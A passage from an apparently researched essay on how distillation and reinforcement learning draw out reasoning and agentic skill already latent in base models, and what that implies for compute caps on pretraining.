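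The teacher's solutions in these experiments were also fairly short, at about 1,300 tokens on average, because the teacher wasn't in its long-reasoning mode. In a separate experiment with long traces, averaging about 9,000 tokens, the choice of loss mattered. Some researchers replace the usual loss for a token, $-\log p$, with $-p$, where $p$ is the student's probability for that token. This changes the size of the gradient on the token's raw score from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$. If the student gives a token 1%, the gradient shrinks from 0.99 to about 0.01. The change improved results on short solutions but hurt them on long ones, and two of the students then wrote more than 20,000 tokens per answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that long traces depend on tokens the student finds unlikely, such as those that start a new approach or end the reasoning. Such habits seem to need a large gradient on unlikely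 tokens, much as missing facts do.

*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that keeping wrong traces can help. A student trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on AIME25, while one trained on only the 421 correct ones scored 43.3%. On the 2025 HMMT competition, the scores were 53.3% and 33.3%. These results are a good reason to keep wrong traces, but they don't show that correctness is unimportant, because the unfiltered set was more than twice as large and filtering had removed many of the longest attempts at difficult problems.

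### When correctness does matter

The final answer is a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning behind it. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten solutions in which a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model got the wrong answer, and found that six had only minor problems. They also read ten solutions with correct answers and found that four were fundamentally flawed. In one of these, the model counted the same cases more than once and reached the correct total by luck.

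They then asked the Gemma model for solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct-answer solutions to train a 2-billion-parameter student. The student scored 23% on MATH500 when the training set had no thoroughly flawed solutions, 18% when a quarter were thoroughly flawed, and 14% when half were. When all of them were, it scored 8%, below its 12% before training. Training on ordinary solutions with wrong answers gave 19%. Local slips seem to harm a student's performance much less than reasoning that makes no sense.

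Correctness also mattered more on an unfamiliar task. On the arithmetic game Countdown, three small base models solved almost no problems before training. They scored 34% to 38% after training on solutions with right answers, but only 16% to 21% after training on solutions with wrong answers. In the maths experiments of Yu and colleagues, by contrast, the students could already do many of the steps and mostly needed to use them better. Errors in the traces do more harm when a student has to learn the steps from them.

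The wording of a solution can affect how well a student model learns from it, even when the mathematics stays the same. Chandra and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter model reword human-written solutions without adding to them. The rewording raised a 9-billion-parameter student's score from 30% to 37%, a better result than training on the larger model's own solutions produced. The reworded text was slightly more predictable to the student before training, which suggests that familiar wording makes the mathematics easier to learn.

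### Where to hesitate

Correct solutions don't seem to matter much in on-policy distillation either. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained students on either 7,000 problems that their teachers had solved or 7,000 that the teachers had got wrong. The average score of one student, Qwen3-1.7B, across six competitions rose from 13.0% to 26.4% with the solved problems and to 26.7% with the unsolved ones. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student also did at least as well with the unsolved problems. The teachers had only one attempt at each problem, so the label "unsolved" is rough, but this probably doesn't explain why there was no disadvantage at all.

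Yang and colleagues argue that the student learns where to consider several ways of continuing. They measure this with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

The entropy of a model's next-token prediction is zero when one token has all the probability, and about 0.69 nats when two tokens have half each. High entropy often marks a point where the reasoning could branch, such as where the model could either continue a calculation or write "suppose" to start a new one.

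To isolate this effect, the researchers built a teacher from the 1.5-billion-parameter student itself. At each token, they matched its uncertainty to that of JustRL, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning, but kept the student's own ranking of the possible tokens. An unmodified copy of the student would have taught it nothing. The student gained 2.2 points in 100 training steps with the modified copy as its teacher, compared with 4.8 points with JustRL as the teacher.

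Nearly half of the gain therefore came without changing which tokens the student preferred. This is some of the most direct evidence that distillation can draw out ability a student already has. But it comes from a small maths model with a closely related teacher, and a stronger or less similar teacher's choice of tokens may add more.

### Tracing sentences back to their source

Another approach is to ask where each sentence of a distilled student's solution came from. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had distilled students solve new problems, then calculated how likely each sentence was under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. They measured this likelihood as $p$, the geometric mean of the sentence's token probabilities, which is 1 divided by its perplexity.

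A sentence counts as the teacher's if $p$ is clearly higher under the teacher than under the original student, and as the student's if $p$ is clearly lower. If $p$ is roughly the same under both but distillation changed it, usually upwards, the sentence counts as boosted. If $p$ is roughly the same under all three models, the sentence counts as shared.

The team analysed two of DeepSeek's students, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the 32-billion-parameter student from the revised version of LIMO. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the text on average. Teacher sentences were especially common near the start, where a solution restates the problem and plans an approach. In the two smaller students, correct solutions contained more teacher sentences than incorrect ones, while boosted sentences were more common in incorrect solutions. In the LIMO student, boosted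 sentences were more common in the later parts of correct solutions.

This fits the idea that a large student already has good habits that a few traces can bring out, while a small one depends more on its teacher. But the teacher's sentences may not have made the answers right, because a student may find it easier to follow its teacher on easy problems. When Liu and colleagues selected training solutions with as many teacher sentences as possible, average scores were 1.7 to 2.5 points higher than with random selection, but this method also tends to select longer solutions.

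The labels are also weaker evidence about ability than their names suggest. Suppose a 20-token sentence has an average token probability of 0.80 under the teacher and 0.72 under the original student. The difference of 0.08 is below the 0.1 threshold the team used for selecting training data, so the sentence doesn't count as a teacher sentence. Yet the teacher is about eight times as likely as the student to write the whole sentence. A teacher sentence may also be one that the student could already write, but less often.

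### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Learning facts seems to change a model differently from learning skills. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, Tang and Yang found that learning the missing tables changed the last layers most, while learning to solve trees mainly changed the early and middle ones. The two sets of changes were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.02 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. By comparison, when the student learned the same task once with forward KL and once with reverse KL, the similarity between the two sets of changes was about 0.5 for the tables and 0.75 for the trees.

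Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce a reasoning model's behaviour by steering its base model. They first sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories by applying a sparse autoencoder to its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns. The categories correspond to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they then trained a direction that, when added to the base model's activations, makes the model more likely to take that kind of step.

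The base model then generated solutions while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to determine the category and added the matching direction to the base model. A small extra network set how strongly to apply it. The researchers measured success by how much this steering closed the accuracy gap between the two models.

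Steering recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for four models trained with reinforcement learning, across three sets of maths problems. The reported average for distilled models is 11%, which appears to include QwQ-32B, a model trained both ways. The average for the four models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 is about 8%. Steering recovered essentially nothing for the two smallest of these and 15% to 20% for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models.

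The fairest comparison is between two reasoning models built on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They did about equally well on MATH500:

| | Trained with reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Base model with steering | 81.8% | 66.4% |
| Reasoning model | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Share of the gap recovered | 60% | 15% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. The result for reinforcement learning is fairly convincing. When they chose the category at random, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two models they tested, and when they steered in random directions, the steered model did worse than its base. But the reasoning model still had to decide where and how to steer. The base model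 could carry out the steps once another model had chosen them, as in the earlier experiment that replaced 4% of a base model's tokens.

The conclusion about distillation is less secure, because low recovery only shows that this method couldn't rebuild the distilled model. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the way they trained the directions could be the cause. A model trained with reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts and may keep writing much like its base model, which would make it easier to imitate with a few directions. A distilled student copies R1's style as well as its reasoning. In the 32-billion-parameter comparison on MATH500, the method had to steer about 23% of tokens for the distilled model and 12% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. All the models were limited to 2,048 tokens, so a base model steered towards R1's long solutions may have run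 out of tokens before finishing. However, the distilled models scored above 90% under the same limit.

The rank-1 LoRA result also suggests that low recovery may be due to the method, since a very small correction recovered most of the gain from distillation in a 32-billion-parameter model. That correction can respond to activation patterns throughout the network, while Venhoff and colleagues add one of a few fixed directions at a single layer. However, DeepSeek's student trained on far more traces and may have changed more.

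### An old signal with a new use

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a case that is partly elicitation and partly transfer. They studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, in DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student. They ran the student's reasoning traces through the original Llama base model and recorded the activations shortly before each backtrack. From these they subtracted the average activation over the traces, which gave a direction that represents what distinguishes those moments.

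Adding this direction to the distilled student made it backtrack much more often, but adding it to the base model had no such effect. A direction calculated from the distilled student's own activations was similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.74) and didn't make the base model backtrack either. The original direction has no strong direct effect on the scores of words like "wait", so it doesn't simply make those words more likely. The base model apparently already had a signal that something was worth reconsidering, but only the distilled student used it to backtrack.

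The evidence comes from one model and covers only part of one habit, backtracking. Ward and colleagues found the direction active in many places where the student didn't backtrack. They measured backtracking by counting words such as "wait" and "hmm", so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. Ward, Lin and colleagues write in a summary of the work that they don't know what concept the direction represents. They investigated whether it might be uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

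Even so, this finding helps interpret the steering experiment, because Venhoff and colleagues tested the same Llama model and its distilled student, and steering closed none of the gap between them. The base model had at least one part of the student's backtracking, but steering couldn't turn it into better answers. Distillation may have added the connection between detecting a problem and responding to it.

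## Do the results from mathematics hold for agents that use tools?

Agentic skill also seems to be partly latent in base models, but there is less evidence for this than in mathematics. Nobody has yet shown clearly that training widens an agent's coverage more than a maths model's. An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action through a tool, such as running a command or searching the web, reads the result and chooses its next action. A trajectory, the agent's counterpart of a reasoning trace, is a record of all the actions and their results. Agents matter here because proposals to cap compute are about systems that act over many steps, while almost all the evidence so far comes from maths problems with checkable answers.

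### Can a base model act as an agent?

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, tried six base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. An agent solves a problem by editing the code so that it passes the developers' tests. Without any post-training, the models solved 7% to 38% of the problems in one attempt and 23% to 59% in eight.

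The result depended heavily on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. On a sample of 100 problems, a Qwen3.5 base model with 35 billion parameters solved 4% when it had to write everything in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33% when the scaffold used a looser layout that resembles ordinary web text and command logs. The parameters were the same, so the difference comes entirely from elicitation. The models had some help, because each run began with the first three steps of an instruction-tuned model's trajectory, which could reveal how the code was organised or which files were relevant.

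The post-trained version of the same Qwen model solved 49% in one attempt, compared with 34% for the base model on the full test. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, the figures were 74% and 38%. Both post-trained models were about twice as likely as their base models to make a valid new edit after a failed test, and they were much better at submitting a finished solution. Qin and colleagues conclude that the base models can already do several parts of the workflow, but less reliably. This fits Qwen better than MiMo, because the Qwen base model solved 56% with eight attempts, more than its post-trained version did with one, while the MiMo base model reached only 59%, well short of its post-trained version's 74%.

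Some of this latent skill may come from agent trajectories in the pretraining data. Qin and colleagues also followed their own 30-billion-parameter model through five stages of pretraining. After two stages without agent trajectories, 97% of its tool calls were valid, but it solved only 10% of the problems. In the third stage, they added trajectory-like data and quadrupled the training context to 32,000 tokens, and the share of problems it solved rose to 27%. They made both changes at once, so the effects can't be separated. But a base model that has trained on other models' trajectories has already gone through some distillation, just like one that has trained on their reasoning traces.

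### Seventy-eight demonstrations

In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the LIMO hypothesis to agents by fine-tuning GLM-4.5 on 78 trajectories. The model has 355 billion parameters, about eleven times as many as the students in s1 and LIMO. Its average score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long software and research tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. A smaller version with 106 billion parameters improved from 17.0% to 34.3%, still below the larger model's score before training.

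Sixty of the training tasks came from working developers and researchers, and GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from code changes on GitHub. GPT-5 and a PhD student then worked through every task together, retrying each one until they succeeded. The trajectories average 42,400 tokens and total about 3.3 million, not far below the 4.7 million in s1K. The count of 78 examples therefore understates the amount of training even more than s1K's count of a thousand traces does.

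The experiment can't show that the skill came from pretraining, because both GLM models had already been post-trained for agent work. Some of the skill probably did come from pretraining, since Qin and colleagues found that the GLM-4.5 base model solved 16% of SWE-bench Verified problems in one attempt and 41% in eight.

It is also unclear how general the improvement was. Xiao and colleagues recorded the demonstrations in the same command-line environment that they used for testing. Their example query is a request for a web version of the board game Gomoku, built up from a basic board to an advanced computer opponent. One of the ten test tasks is nearly identical, so if that query was among the 78 used for training, the model had in effect practised a tenth of the test.

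Scores on other tests changed much less. The paper reports that the average over a wider set of benchmarks rose from 43.0% to 57.2%, but that set includes AgencyBench, and the trained model's listed scores average 54.0%, not 57.2%. The average over the other seven measures rose from 42.1% to 45.6%. Outside the command-line environment, the average over those seven rose from 48.7% to 50.0%.

Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on 10,000 examples from another dataset for coding agents, which gave 47.8% on AgencyBench. With 7,610 examples for web agents, the score was 36.7%, and with 260 trajectories from a third dataset it was 29.2%. As with LIMO's NuminaMath comparison, this suggests that how well the training data match the test matters more than the number of examples, but it doesn't show that 78 good demonstrations are better than 10,000 equally good ones.

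### From hundreds of trajectories to hundreds of thousands

Software agents provide a better test of how much training is needed, because several teams have trained the same model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) used 491 trajectories. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports results for 500 and about 5,000, and *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) describes training on 313,000. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the model's score before training as 7.0% in the SWE-Gym study and 14.3% in the SWE-smith study.

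| Training data | Trajectories | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 20.6% |
| *SWE-smith*, small set | 500 | 28.2% |
| *SWE-smith*, full set | 5,016 | 40.2% |
| SWE-HERO | about 313,000 | 62.2% |

A few hundred trajectories roughly doubled or tripled the score, and from 500 trajectories upwards, each tenfold increase added about 12 points. On AIME25, by contrast, students trained on about a thousand traces matched one trained on 800,000. The steady rise suggests that trajectories do more than prompt software agents to use what they already know, although the agents may simply need more practice to do long tasks reliably. The teachers and scaffolds also differed, and more data didn't always help. *SWE-Dev* (2025) reports 36.6% for a 32-billion-parameter student, with 2,300 correct trajectories and 17,000 unchecked ones to draw on.

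There is little good evidence on how student size affects the results. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports 33.4% for a 4-billion-parameter student after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 61.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one, but the two come from different generations of Qwen. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports 48.6% for a 72-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same data as the SWE-smith student, which scored 40.2%. The Kimi-Dev model had already been trained on coding tasks, so its size may not explain the difference. In *LIMI*, where the training data was the same, the larger model gained 28 points and the smaller one 17. This matches the pattern in mathematics, but it is one comparison on ten tasks.

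### Does training widen an agent's coverage?

Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three tests of tool use, with up to 128 attempts at each task. The base models often overtook the post-trained ones as the number of attempts grew. One might have expected post-training to widen coverage instead, since base models have seen far less tool use than mathematics.

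The clearest case was Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters on WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. The base model solved 88% of the tasks at least once, compared with 56% for the post-trained model. However, the post-trained model solved 26% of the tasks on every attempt, while the base model solved none of them every time. The 31-billion-parameter base model had solved more tasks than its post-trained version after about three attempts, while the smallest Gemma base model had still not caught up after 128.

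To summarise such curves, Oh and colleagues measure how much a model gains from repeated attempts:

$$S(K)=\frac{P_K-\text{average of } P_1,\dots,P_{K-1}}{1-P_1}$$

Here $P_k$ is the model's pass@$k$. The "sharpening tax" is the base model's $S(K)$ minus the post-trained model's. With 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and test. But the tax can be positive even when coverage hasn't fallen. Suppose a base model solves 50%, 60% and 70% of tasks with one, two and three attempts, and the trained model solves 50%, 70% and 70%. Their $S(3)$ values are 0.3 and 0.2, so the tax is 0.1, though both models have the same coverage of 70%.

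The tests are also easier than the work that agents now do. In one of them, ACEBench, only 20 of the 770 tasks are agentic tasks with several turns. In WebShop, a model that tries many purchases may sometimes buy the right product by luck. The developers of these models don't disclose their full training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning or distillation.

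Oh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen model on two simple games. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 20.7% to 46.5% but lowered pass@128 from 76.6% to 55.0%. When they made the model's attempts more random on tasks it usually failed and less random on those it usually solved, pass@1 was 61.1% and pass@128 was 69.7%. This avoided some of the loss in coverage, but none of their training methods exceeded the starting model's coverage on either game.

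Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used 200 problems to train the same 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Each question in the most demanding of their 100-question tests required two searches, the second of which depended on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each question, the starting model solved 77, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81, and the model fine-tuned on worked trajectories solved 73.

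The evidence for wider coverage is weak. After reinforcement learning, the model solved five new questions and no longer solved one, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time by chance. A model that fails a question 64 times could also still have a success rate of nearly 5% on it. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to the model choosing better among strategies it already had. The evidence for a gap between the two training methods is stronger, because nine questions were solved only after reinforcement learning and one only after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model tried about 15 different search sequences per question, compared with 40 for the starting model. But it was trained on trajectories built from the dataset's answer labels, so the result is weak evidence about learning from a strong teacher.

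No study has yet compared a distilled agent's coverage with that of its own base model over hundreds of attempts, as Yue and colleagues did in mathematics. *Kimi-Dev* reports that its fine-tuned agent solved 74.0% of SWE-bench Verified in ten attempts, but not what the model could solve before that fine-tuning. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) reports that giving a software agent guidance during reinforcement learning helped more as the number of attempts grew. That comparison was with an agent trained without guidance, so it doesn't show whether either agent gained coverage over the starting model.

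### How much tool use is in the pretraining text?

The main argument for transfer is that pretraining text contains few records of anyone using tools over many steps. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) say this about the pretraining text for NVIDIA's Nemotron models in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. They mid-trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 100 billion tokens each, one with a small share of agent trajectories in the data and one with none, then fine-tuned both in the same way. Compared with no mid-training, mid-training without trajectories raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 0.8 points, and mid-training with them raised it by 3.8.

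Two other results also suggest that ordinary pretraining doesn't teach a model everything it needs to work as an agent. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports that agent performance kept rising with the logarithm of the amount of agent data in mid-training, up to 340 billion tokens. In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), a base model with extra training on agent data did better than the original after every kind of fine-tuning tested.

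Pretraining text includes code, bug reports and command logs, so a base model may know how to do each part of a software task without having seen how the parts are combined. The same hard case arises in mathematics. The Nemotron model also scored 59.7% without any mid-training, after 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning. That is far more training than a few hundred demonstrations provide, and it could teach the model a great deal.

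### Can tools make up for missing knowledge?

An agent can look up facts that its base model never learned, so gaps in the model's knowledge limit it less, although it still needs the skill to search well and use what it finds. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, models correctly answered almost no questions that compared two things when they couldn't search, but more than 80% with search and 64 attempts. Such questions often have only two plausible answers, though, so a score near zero suggests that without search the models often failed to answer at all.

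Tools can also do work that a model does badly. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) compares a maths model that can use tools with one that reasons only in text. On 512 olympiad-level problems, the model with tools solved 51% with one attempt, against 36% for the text-only model. With 256 attempts the scores were 82% and 68%, so repeated attempts barely narrowed the gap. By contrast, *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) reports that when agents answering questions about images called a tool, they could most often have answered correctly without it.

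A teacher's knowledge can also be stored outside the student's parameters. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes methods that store it in notes, reusable programs or the scaffold. For instance, a weaker model might follow a debugging procedure that a stronger one wrote down. Tests of the model alone would miss this kind of transfer.

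### Do long tasks favour larger base models?

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If an agent makes an unrecoverable mistake with probability $e$ at each step, its chance of finishing $n$ steps is $(1-e)^n$. Two agents with error rates of 1% and 2% would finish a ten-step task 90% and 82% of the time, respectively. On a hundred-step task, the figures would be 37% and 13%. If larger base models make fewer mistakes per step, their advantage should grow with the length of the task.

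The Nemotron results are consistent with this. After 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning and no mid-training, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified and a 120-billion-parameter model scored 72.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, they scored 32.0% and 53.9%. But the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also harder in other ways, and the models differ in more than size.

Real agents can also recover from mistakes, which weakens the argument. An agent with a 2% error rate that notices and repairs half of its mistakes does about as well as one with a 1% error rate that repairs none. Students learn fairly easily from a teacher to check their work and change course, so distillation could make up for some of a smaller model's disadvantage. How much is unknown, because none of these studies measures how often agents of different sizes make mistakes at each step or recover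 from them.

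## If pretraining sets the ceiling, how tightly does a compute cap bind?

If traces can only bring out what pretraining put in, a legal limit on pretraining also limits distillation. This ceiling argument has three premises:

- Post-training can't take a model far past what its base model could already do.
- What a base model can do depends on how much compute its developer spent on training it.
- Developers who are subject to the cap can't get hold of a base model that exceeds it.

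Each premise is only partly true. A cap would probably hold back new models more than the success of s1 suggests. But strong base models are already public, and better data and methods keep raising what a developer can do with a fixed amount of compute.

### A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. In training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

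$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (only the active ones, if the model uses a subset for each token) and $D$ is the number of training tokens.

According to Alibaba's technical report, Qwen2.5 was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. At that count, the 32B base model, with 32.5 billion parameters, took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the 7B model, with 7.6 billion, took about 8.2 × 10²³. The token count describes the whole series, so it may not be exact for each size. DeepSeek built its 7B student on the maths version, which was trained on roughly another trillion tokens, bringing the total to about 8.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

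Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their cap would have ruled out the 32-billion-parameter base model and the 14-billion-parameter one, which took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but not the 7-billion-parameter one.

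Fine-tuning barely changes these totals. The s1 run took about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the formula. Its 16 chips could have performed at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in 26 minutes, and even that upper bound is less than a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter student on DeepSeek's 800,000 traces took more, about 10²¹ FLOP if the traces averaged 10,000 tokens and the student went through them three times. That is still far too little to push the student over the cap.

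| Student | Pretraining compute | Base model allowed? | Traces | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 7B student | 8.7 × 10²³ | yes | 800,000 | 55.5% |
| s1, 32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | no | 1,000 | 50.0%, or 56.7% with budget forcing |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | no | 800,000 | 72.6% |

With enough traces, the permitted model does about as well as s1, which used a forbidden one. It scores 17 points below the best model in the table, or about five problems out of 30. That gap might be smaller, since the appendix of the s1 paper gives DeepSeek's larger student only 58.3%. On other tests the gap is wider than the appendix figure would suggest. In DeepSeek's own results, the smaller student is 13 points behind the larger one on GPQA Diamond and 20 behind on LiveCodeBench. AIME24 is also a small test from 2024, well below what the strongest systems can now do, so the example is weak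 evidence about the abilities that a cap would be meant to prevent.

A developer could train a stronger model than the 7-billion-parameter one under this cap. Alibaba trained that model on more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, which makes a small model perform well for its size while needing little compute to run. A 2022 DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla, found that around 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of training compute. At that ratio, 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a model with about 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. A developer could also train a 32-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens instead of 18 trillion. Larger students tend to gain more from a few traces, so the cap may actually lower AIME24 scores by less than 17 points.

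The example also overstates what distillation could achieve under the cap, because the teacher model exceeded it. DeepSeek made R1 from a base model that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimate R1's total at around 4 × 10²⁴. If the cap had always been in force, there would have been no R1 to generate the traces.

### How far past its base can a model go?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives a version of the ceiling argument in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He writes that other training methods are "mostly *harnessing*" the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. He proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

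To support the idea, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models on its own code, which the models had not seen. Log-perplexity is the average next-token loss, so lower is better. The results are evidence both for and against the ceiling argument. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. On this reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

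*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about equal pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on what appears to be the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. If so, the difference is about 16 months of progress at the 16.6 points a year that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates for the best models. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

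Pachocki could still be right about where the ability came from. GPT-4's base model may have contained much that OpenAI took three years to bring out. Whether or not he is right, a regulator who had frozen pretraining at GPT-4's level would have seen most of the same progress. A ceiling only slows developers once they get near it, and Yue and colleagues found that RLVR left models more than 40 points short of what their base model could solve in 256 attempts.

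The chart may also understate improvement in pretraining. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which can affect the scores, and it says the set of unseen code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has asked whether the curve's shape reflects how OpenAI measured it, since newer models train on more code.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, avoids some of these problems by using 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. They have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity on new text, in a way that doesn't depend on how the model splits it, and fitted

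$$\text{capability} = a + b \times \text{log-perplexity} + c \times \text{release date}$$

where $c$ is the yearly improvement among models whose base models predict text equally well. It came to 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. The ratio is 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%, and it hardly changed when Ivanov replaced code with web pages or other text. Ivanov concludes that capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

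That estimate comes from a period without a cap, so it may not predict progress under one. Progress could be faster, because developers would have more reason to work on post-training. But it might also be slower, because makers of downloadable models can train them on the outputs of stronger closed models. Some of the 6.9 points may come from improvements in those teachers, which a cap would slow.

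### Measuring post-training in units of compute

A policymaker choosing a cap needs to know how much extra pretraining a given improvement in post-training is worth. In 2023, Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas introduced a measure of this called the compute-equivalent gain. Let $S(C)$ be the test score of a model trained with compute $C$, and $S^{+}(C)$ its score after the improvement. The gain is the number $g$ for which

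$$S(gC) = S^{+}(C)$$

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* covered fine-tuning, prompting, tools and software scaffolds. Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. An improvement worth a twentyfold increase would make a model trained at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap perform like an unimproved model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

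In the worked example with the Qwen students, distilling on 800 times as many traces raised AIME24 scores by roughly as much as a fourfold increase in pretraining compute would. Part of that gain comes from starting with a maths-specialised model, and the same comparison on programming would probably give a smaller multiple.

Estimates for reasoning models in general are less clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a one-off jump when these models appeared, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Within the same few months, developers began using more computation at answer time, doing more reinforcement learning and having models write out their reasoning, so each one's contribution is hard to estimate. The gain also depends on the test. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where a model has five chances to submit working code and no outside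 tools.

Models above a compute cap can use the same post-training as models below it. If every model gets the twentyfold compute-equivalent gain, the one with more pretraining is still likely to be ahead, so a large gain doesn't mean that capped developers can keep up with uncapped ones. The gain is more relevant to a cap meant to keep all models below a fixed level of ability. Such a cap has to be low enough that models stay below that level even with the best post-training anyone will apply, including methods not yet invented.

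### What the same compute buys later

The ceiling argument also depends on a stable relation between compute and ability, but that relation changes quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three similar estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a set level of performance has halved about every 8 months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guesses that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and a study by Gundlach and others puts the yearly improvement at about threefold.

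At Epoch AI's rate, a developer could match Qwen2.5's 32-billion-parameter model, which took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, with 10²⁴ FLOP after a little over 14 months. Alibaba released that model in September 2024, so the cap might have permitted an equivalent model by the end of 2025. To keep the ceiling where it was, a regulator would have to divide the cap by 2.8 every year.

Much of the improvement in pretraining comes from better text. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models with combinations of the public training methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, better data had the same effect as 12 times as much compute, and better methods the same effect as 3.7 times as much. If the two effects multiply, together they equal about 44 times as much compute, so the compute needed for the same result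 halved every 13 months. This is slower than Epoch AI's estimate, though the models were tiny and the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions.

The 8-billion-parameter models trained by Akter and colleagues show how much difference data can make. Each took about 5 × 10²² FLOP to pretrain by the formula, a twentieth of the cap, and the best scored 45.2% on AIME24 after post-training. But its pretraining text included reasoning traces from stronger models, so distillation had already helped raise its ceiling.

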